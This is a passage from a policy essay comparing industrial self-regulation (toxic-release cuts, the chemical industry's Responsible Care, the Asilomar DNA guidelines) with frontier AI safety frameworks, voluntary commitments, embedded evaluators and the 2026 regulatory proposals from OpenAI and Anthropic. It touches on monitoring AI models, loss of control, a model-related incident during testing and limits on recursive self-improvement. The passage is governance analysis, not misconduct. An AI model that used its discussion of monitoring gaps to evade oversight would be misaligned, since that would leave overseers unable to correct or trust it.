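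Each additional member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate lower by about 5 percent of the average. This effect is modest, since the average state had only 2.2 members per thousand. States with more members also made larger cuts over the period. Montana was the only state where the rate did not fall, and Maxwell and colleagues suspect that campaigning was still too expensive there. The Anaconda Copper company had dominated the state's politics for much of the twentieth century.

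The results support the idea that public pressure made companies pollute less. They are weaker evidence that the companies were heading off a law, because the study did not track any bills or show that legislators lost interest after the cuts. Embarrassment could explain part of the reduction. Maxwell and colleagues cite a finding that companies whose share prices fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their releases more than their industry peers. Education and voting might also affect pollution in other ways, for instance by influencing which factories a state attracts.

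### Do modest steps satisfy people?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) examined whether voluntary action by companies reduces demand for regulation. They ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, using six environmental issues, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*.

Malhotra (2019) illustrates the design with plastic packaging. Participants first said how strongly they supported strict regulation, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary scheme and said again how strongly they supported the regulation. The scheme varied in whether companies promised containers with 70 or only 30 percent recycled content, and in whether every company in the industry had joined or only half.

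All three groups became less supportive of strict regulation, even when the voluntary scheme was modest. The effect was strongest when every company took part. The researchers then used simulations to estimate how often supporters of regulation would come out on top:

| Voluntary scheme | Supporters of regulation dominate |
|---|---|
| None | 68% of cases |
| All companies, weak standard | 16% |
| All companies, demanding standard | 4% |

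A demanding standard that only half the companies adopted made little difference. Participants were much more impressed by a weaker standard that the whole industry adopted, which is odd if people care mainly about the amount of plastic. Assuming companies are the same size and the rest recycle nothing, an industry where half the companies use 70 percent recycled content averages 35 percent, slightly more than one where every company uses 30 percent. Malhotra suggests that a scheme covering everyone looks like a real substitute for a law, and concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

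The drop from 68 to 16 percent is very large, and I would not expect a real legislature to move that far. Malhotra and colleagues gave people a short description of a scheme. Those people did not later see whether promises were kept, or hear a campaign group point out the scheme's faults. Supporting a ban in a survey also takes no organising, so the experiments leave out the organising costs that the economic model depends on. But the officials' reaction matters, because a company that persuades them may not need to persuade anyone else.

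### Responsible Care: promises without penalties

In the economic model, a company that could quietly remove its pollution controls would gain nothing by installing them, because consumers would expect it to remove them. People in the experiments seem to have been more trusting. If the public is trusting, an industry might do best by making big promises and then doing little to keep them.

The American chemical industry had good reason to make promises in the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) compares this shared reputation to a common pasture, which any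 careless user can spoil for the rest.

In October 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to follow these practices but set no targets for the results. A company had to work on reducing waste, for example, but could choose the size of the reduction, and a programme to save office paper might have counted. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

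King and Lenox used the same federal reports of toxic releases as Maxwell and colleagues, but followed individual factories. Their data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

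Large companies and well-known ones were more likely to belong to the programme, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly.

The finding that members improved more slowly is the less certain of these results. It stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox were more confident that membership had not made companies improve faster.

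The industry's total pollution fell by nearly half over the decade, and it fell faster after 1990, mainly among non-members. This may be because Responsible Care shifted attention from its members to other firms. Barnett and King later found that the programme reduced the harm that members' troubles did to the rest of the industry. If so, it did more to protect the industry's reputation than to reduce pollution.

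It is unclear whether the programme also headed off a law. Lenox reports that the trade association gave avoiding government intervention as one of its reasons for the programme, but neither study examines what Congress would have done without it.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where an industry body inspected its members' plants with apparent success. The body could report its findings to the federal regulator and did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a public agency or independent inspectors. Trade associations are poorly placed to punish their members, partly because competition law limits how they can do so and partly because members can leave.

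Responsible Care did eventually change. The Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry was by then defending it by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry also began disciplining companies that broke the rules, and that members became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He gives his own research with Lenox some of the credit, so he is not a neutral judge, but the changes fit their original diagnosis.

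### Asilomar: guidelines in place of a law

Biologists had made a more famous attempt at restraint in the 1970s. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms, and some worried about what they might create. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to combine genes from a bacterium with a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object because he was worried about work with bacteria that live in the human gut.

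*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how a panel of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the risks. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume work with safety precautions matched to the supposed danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, turned their report into guidelines in June 1976. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

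Congress considered going further. In 1977, four committees held extensive hearings on bills that ranged from licensing researchers and laboratories to halting the research completely. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. Congress also took no action on a 1980 bill that would have made companies and others not covered by the guidelines notify the government of their work. By then many people thought the early fears had been exaggerated, and NIH was relaxing its rules.

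The guidelines probably helped head off the law, but scientists also lobbied hard. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) says that New York's governor vetoed a restrictive state bill in 1977 only after furious lobbying by biologists. The same article blames the failure of Senator Edward Kennedy's bill for a federal biology commission partly on a feud between two House chairmen. Congress might not have passed a law even without the guidelines.

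The scientists' restraint also created some of the demand for a law. Donald Fredrickson, who issued the guidelines as director of NIH, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the agreement led to years of angry argument in town meetings, courts and legislatures. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT halted some experiments at the city council's request while a citizens' board studied them. The council later let the work resume under standards only slightly stricter than the federal guidelines, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

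In the economic model, consumers already dislike the pollution, and voluntary action only makes them less willing to campaign. At Asilomar, by contrast, restraint came with a public warning about a danger that few people had heard of. A warning makes a law seem more valuable and the problem easier to learn about, so it can increase the demand for regulation even as the restraint reduces it. Frontier developers who would rather not have a law run the same risk when they warn of catastrophe while promising to be careful.

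Unlike Responsible Care, the guidelines also carried a penalty, because an agency could enforce them on any researcher it funded. In 1981 two scientists proposed making them entirely voluntary. The NIH advisory committee rejected the idea in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory at institutions with NIH funding. Companies that took no federal money did not face this penalty.

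### How far this applies to AI

Parts of the economic model fit frontier AI well. The public is large and scattered, the subject is technical, and campaigning is expensive, while the leading developers are few enough to coordinate. Developers can also achieve the breadth that impressed people in the experiments, as the Seoul commitments showed. But the public is better off in the model because the restraint is permanent, whereas companies can rewrite their promises.

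The model also depends on the public being able to judge what a law would be worth. Consumers who know that a law is worth 60 will not settle for too little. With catastrophic AI risk, nobody knows whether a law is worth 6 or 6,000, and much of the evidence comes from the companies that would have to obey it. The public may accept a small concession it would have refused had it known more if the companies play down the danger, or demand too much if they exaggerate it.

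Restraint is much harder to see in AI than in chemicals. Maxwell and colleagues assume that consumers can observe pollution in the air and water even if they can't trace it to a particular company. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care because federal law made factories report what they released, and they note that such a study would be nearly impossible in many industries. A developer's restraint consists largely of tests it runs, safeguards it builds and models it decides not to release. Outsiders mostly learn about these from the developer, so a safety policy is more like a Responsible Care code than a measured fall in emissions. Embedded evaluators could make outsiders less dependent on the developer's account if they can publish what they find.

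The timing of the harm may matter most. Toxic releases happen every year, so people who accept a weak promise can see the pollution continue and start campaigning later. The model leaves out this second chance because it has only one round. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later economic model that includes boycotts and follows events over time, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A few years' delay might be worth the savings when a pollutant does its damage slowly, but if an AI system could cause a catastrophe at once, the public might discover that the restraint was inadequate only after the harm was done.

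Some AI dangers would give warning. The Hugging Face incident did little damage and gave legislators something to investigate. Biologists learned a good deal about recombinant DNA by working under precautions that they could later relax. Voluntary restraint makes more sense for dangers that produce small failures before large ones, as long as outsiders hear about the small failures.

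## Voluntary commitments and company safety frameworks

Most of a frontier developer's promises about dangerous models are conditional. The company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model has a certain ability. A frontier safety framework collects these promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal framework that pairs each threshold for danger with a threshold for the strength of the safeguards. When a model reaches the danger threshold, the company must meet the safeguard threshold. If it can't, it should pause development or release until it can.

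### How a framework works

OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability levels for each danger. A model rated High could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and one rated Critical could open a new route.

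For biological weapons, the process runs roughly like this:

1. **Capability level.** A model is High if it could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.
2. **Test.** OpenAI can't ask novices to make a pathogen, so it runs automated tests of related skills. If the scores suggest that the model may have reached the level, specialists investigate further.
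3. **Safeguard.** OpenAI must reduce the risk sufficiently before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, because it could do harm before anyone releases it.
4. **Decision.** An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use other tools for its users, as having High capability in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice enough to meet that threshold, but it added the safeguards as a precaution, including automatic monitoring for dangerous biological content. The framework worked here, but the tests were inconclusive, so OpenAI's managers had to decide. Managers at another company could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same results without clearly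 breaking a similar promise.

OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

### From the White House to Seoul

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Two months earlier, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made looser promises after negotiations with the Biden administration. They agreed to test models internally and externally before release, protect model weights from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Some of the eight commitments were very broad, such as using AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

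Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September 2023, and the White House (2024) announced Apple as the sixteenth company the following July. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted at the time that companies faced no punishment for breaking the commitments. Older law could still have covered some breaches, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. The companies said the commitments would last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

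Days after the July 2023 announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. They set its aims, which were to support safety research, identify good practice and share knowledge with governments and others. Its membership resembles that of the trade association behind Responsible Care, but the Forum began without a detailed code for its members to follow.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with 16 companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more companies signed later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company would define the level at which a risk became intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below that level. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

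The Seoul promise is demanding, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before Seoul, so the governments were largely asking other companies to adopt a format that the leading ones had invented. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, Stelling and colleagues counted only twelve published frameworks, and the Seoul text set no penalty for companies that had not published one.

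### A confidential framework

After Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about AI-aided cyberattacks, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order told officials to design a voluntary review of new models, in which a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the National Security Agency administers the review's classified benchmarks.

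OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are among the companies the framework covers, reviewed officials' draft and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They reportedly wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, during development without government interference.

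On 3 August the White House announced that it had met its deadline but would not tell Axios what the AI framework contained (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the next day officials met leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only participating companies will receive the details.

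The public does not know exactly what the companies agreed to and cannot tell whether they keep to it. According to The Next Web, a company can decline to take part without penalty. Participants have few protections. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline for the government to reply and does not define the standard for designating a model, which leaves a developer little basis for a challenge.

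Some of the secrecy is reasonable because a detailed public test of hacking ability would also be useful to hackers, as Campus Technology observes. But this is a much stronger reason to withhold the test questions than the procedure. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups accepted that officials might withhold some portions of the framework and asked them to publish the standards, requirements and structure. The signatories, who ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, also worried that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones.

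### The White House Accord

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did much of the drafting of the next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It began with a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped shape, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). These accounts rely on unnamed sources, although two news organisations reached the same conclusion about Zuckerberg's role.

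Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House's later statement lists xAI under SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch, but their companies did not sign.

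*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and tries to ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Banks and other large companies use a similar structure to manage financial risk.

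The Accord sets no penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. Competitors have a motive to expose one another, but they would need to know what was happening inside each other's laboratories. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

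It originally had no timetable either. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
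| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is complying |

The dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but are much less useful for judging whether a company has done the work well. An auditor hired on the last day of December may have to wait a month for the minimum standards it is meant to check, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The board meeting is only something the companies "will aim" to hold, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

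### Do companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit for behaviour that the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

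A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The scores are therefore better evidence of openness than of safety. Some of the sixteen companies also mainly sold chips or business software, so promises about powerful new models suited them less well than OpenAI. But the public can't rely on a promise if nobody outside the company can tell whether it has been kept, and the study reflects badly on the companies in that respect.

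Stelling and colleagues examined what the twelve published frameworks committed companies to do. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54 percent overall, a figure called the "peer ceiling".

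| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting and measuring acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is the more informative figure because AI's newness is a poor excuse for lacking a measure that a competitor has already adopted, even if a company might fairly object to being held to the standards of nuclear power. The gap is widest in governance, which depends least on unsolved technical problems. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. The Accord calls for an internal checking team and a board committee, so some of these scores should rise if the companies honour it.

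Other weaknesses will be harder to repair. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Most said almost nothing about how they would look for dangers outside the usual categories, and for loss of control they tended to describe research they hoped to do. Companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which does not commit them to taking those steps.

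Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does, that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. A careless company with a long document could therefore score higher than a careful one with a thin document. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which advocates stronger AI risk management, and some of them had written the earlier paper from which the criteria came. A different group might have chosen other criteria, but it would probably agree that phrases like "may consider" don't bind companies.

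OpenAI's 83 percent should not be compared with Anthropic's 34 percent, because Wang and colleagues assessed how far companies had shown that they kept their promises, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how much companies had promised. A company could do well in the first study by promising little and documenting it thoroughly. Neither group could observe what companies did internally.

### Evaluators inside the companies

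On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had embedded six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

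More organisations assess OpenAI, so it is less likely that all of them will miss the same problem. But an assessor limited to an agreed scope may not be free to follow a problem beyond it. Redaction matters at both companies because the details a company has most reason to keep confidential, such as how its monitoring fails, may be the ones readers need to judge the conclusion. A simple remedy would be to let evaluators state publicly when a redaction has removed something important to their findings.

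Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two have similar access but different authority. Bank examiners work for a public supervisor that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's staff are there by agreement. King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with nuclear power, where industry inspectors could take their findings to a federal regulator. Embedded evaluators have no such regulator.

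### When a promise becomes a legal duty

A law can make a company's voluntary commitments enforceable. California's SB 53 does this by fining large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest fine for a single violation would be 0.2 percent of that amount. Similarly, in the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

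Companies have a reason to promise less once their promises are enforceable. A clear commitment to pause at a certain test score creates a legal risk, which a company can reduce by writing that it "may consider" pausing. The law could therefore make frameworks more reliable but weaken the commitments in them. Minimum criteria, such as those in the EU code, partly address this problem.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices align with the California law and the EU code. According to its own text, the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI may have separated the documents because regulators ask for particular information in a particular form. But having two documents could also let a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the document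 that the state enforces. It is unclear whether California's attorney general would accept this division.

Pressure can also make a promise compulsory without a law. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this has happened to the review under Executive Order 14409. It says the administration now decides which standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, and that this amounts to a licensing system, in which a company must get permission before it acts.

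Its evidence is a sequence of events in the summer of 2026. The order of 2 June stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

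The Center infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with a large customer, or have shared the government's concern about the model. The delay lasted only twelve days. Because it came before officials had finished the review framework, it is better evidence of what the government can get by asking than of how the framework works. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that no single step created a licensing system.

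The wording of the order supports the Center more than it might appear to. Under the disclaimer, nothing *in this section* authorises licensing, but the government keeps its powers under other laws, including export control. A developer can decline the review without breaking any rule, but it cannot be sure that officials will not use those other powers against its next model. As long as that threat is credible, the company's choice is less free than the word "voluntary" suggests.

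"Licensing" may be too generous a term for the arrangement. Ordinary licensing laws have public criteria, and a company that is refused can usually demand reasons and go to court. Developers in the 2026 review have no public criteria. The Center wants Congress to preserve the power to hold back a dangerous model, but to grant it openly and temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

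## The regulators that developers have proposed

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the development of AI models above a certain capability and be able to revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Later that month Altman and two colleagues wrote that the most powerful projects would probably also need an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, wanted the data centres that ran the most capable models to be licensed as well. Three years after OpenAI asked Congress for a licensing system, the Center for American Progress complained that the administration had created one without a law.

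An older design gave most of the work to private companies. In 2019 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the results it wanted, such as a limit on accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete for its business. The design would attract money and expertise that governments lack, but developers would favor lenient regulators, and the government would need some of that expertise itself to detect the leniency.

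Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted expert bodies to set safety standards, developers to register and report on their most capable models, and authorities to enforce the rules, possibly through licences.

Amodei was more hesitant. He wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had foreseen in 2023 and 2024 that AI might help make biological weapons, but that nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could easily have produced pointless paperwork. He cites the Collingridge dilemma himself. By June 2026, the two companies had roughly swapped positions. OpenAI was proposing a federal evaluator that could not stop a release, while Anthropic wanted the government to have that power.

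### Two designs from June 2026

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026. Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, saying it was more confident about some parts than others. Both companies wrote mainly for Congress, and both would keep the state laws' main duties, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They disagree about who should assess a model and what should happen if the assessment is unfavourable.

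| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Frontier developers, with some duties only for "large" ones or the "most capable" models; no figures | Developers of models that take more than 10^25 training operations, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Which risks count? | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; misalignment and loss of control; recursive self-improvement | Biological weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; automated research that could make these worse |
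| Who tests? | The developer, then CAISI before public release; certified outside assessors at intervals | The developer, then at least one independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later |
| Who sets the test methods? | CAISI, working with developers and others | Developers choose and describe their own tests; the government helps develop standards for evaluators |
| Can the state block a release? | No | Yes, after certain violations, if lawmakers choose that option |
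| What if the evaluator is late? | The developer may release the model without penalty | A missing or rushed evaluation counts as a violation |
| Who pays? | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire their own auditors | Government money or a common industry fund, so that evaluators do not depend on one developer |

Anthropic's compute threshold is ten times lower than the one in the state laws. But a company would also have to meet the revenue or spending test, so the duties would not apply to a small developer with one large model. Anthropic's list of weapons is shorter than OpenAI's. It leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, perhaps because a released pathogen copies itself and spreads without further help from the attacker, a point made in another context in the framework.

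OpenAI proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and fund it, with a director who reports to the commerce secretary or another senior official. CAISI would get the power to hire quickly, access to classified computers, and staff and data from the national security agencies. Compulsory evaluations would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise. It would then examine what each of the most capable models could do, how well the safeguards worked and how much risk remained, and would recommend improvements. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

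A test before release reveals little about models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI therefore proposes that assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine internal models, security, monitoring and progress towards recursive self-improvement. Large developers would also hire an auditor each year to check whether they were following the law and their own safety frameworks.

Anthropic's proposal relies more on published documents. A developer would issue a system card, which describes a model's abilities and tests, with each release that was significantly more capable or less protected than earlier ones. At least every six months, it would also publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including substantially riskier ones that it used only internally. An independent evaluator would read the full report without redactions, use the company's most capable models and question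 the company. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions and whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. The market for regulators proposed by Hadfield and Clark, who left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, has this weakness. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators for rigour and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would be paid from a common fund. Random assignment would do more for their independence than the fund would, because if developers chose their own evaluators, an evaluator could still lose work by annoying a developer.

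Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, asks for legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases, beyond anything in current law or in the bills before Congress. The full framework offers lawmakers a set of options for creating that authority. A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
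2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as released and with their safeguards working, pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's advice allows for quite a strong regulator or a rather weak one. The agency could seek fines, forbid a developer to release further models until it corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict the use of models already on the market. Lawmakers could limit these powers by making the agency go to court for each remedy, or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. They could also start with a lighter version and strengthen it later.

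In an essay published with the framework, Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs. He wrote that a government should have a dangerous model's release "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But the framework is less strict than the rules for drugs and aircraft. A drug company in the United States must wait for approval before it sells a new drug, while Anthropic's framework would not require approval for a new model. The independent evaluator reviews the developer's most recent risk report, and penalties follow a violation. The framework is closer to American car regulation, in which carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator can order a recall.

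### Powers over training

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and sets out five principles for an AI law. Amodei calls them an early outline. The essay appeared at the end of November, when Democrats had won both houses of Congress and were due to take control in January.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| When the company assesses risk | At least every six months, and in a system card for major releases | Each time it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally |
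| Who tests from outside | At least one independent evaluator | Government agencies, organisations they license, or both |
| Evaluators working inside the company | Not required | Required |
| What the government could stop | Releases, and in extreme cases the use of released models | Releases, internal use and training |
| Limit on recursive self-improvement | None | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next |
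| Limit on the general rate of progress | None | The government could stop models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security |

Power over internal models is the largest change. Parekh (2026) observes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that a model kept inside the company can still malfunction or be stolen. The Hugging Face incident, for example, began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so neither a release test nor a power to block releases would have prevented it. OpenAI's blueprint provides for outside assessments of internal models, but it requires a CAISI evaluation only before public release.

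In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei says he wants a law rather than promises because even if most developers behaved safely, one that didn't could put the public at risk. This argument is more persuasive for dangers that spread beyond a company's customers, such as a pathogen or a botnet, than for a faulty product that harms only its buyers.

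#### The waiting period

AI companies already use models to write code and make their chips run more efficiently. Amodei does not want to ban this, but he worries about models that build their successors with no human intervention or understanding, so he needs a rule that separates the two. Under the waiting period, a developer could finish a significantly more capable model but could not use it to improve later models until the time was up. If the wait were 90 days, a developer that finished a model on 1 January could not use it to build a successor until April. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

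Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much each version would delay AI progress. If every improvement from January 2027 had to wait 60 to 90 days, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development.

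Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model gives a resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both assessments could be right, because postponing a training run can reduce a company's lead substantially while its researchers keep working and lose little time.

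#### Thresholds or a cap on computing power

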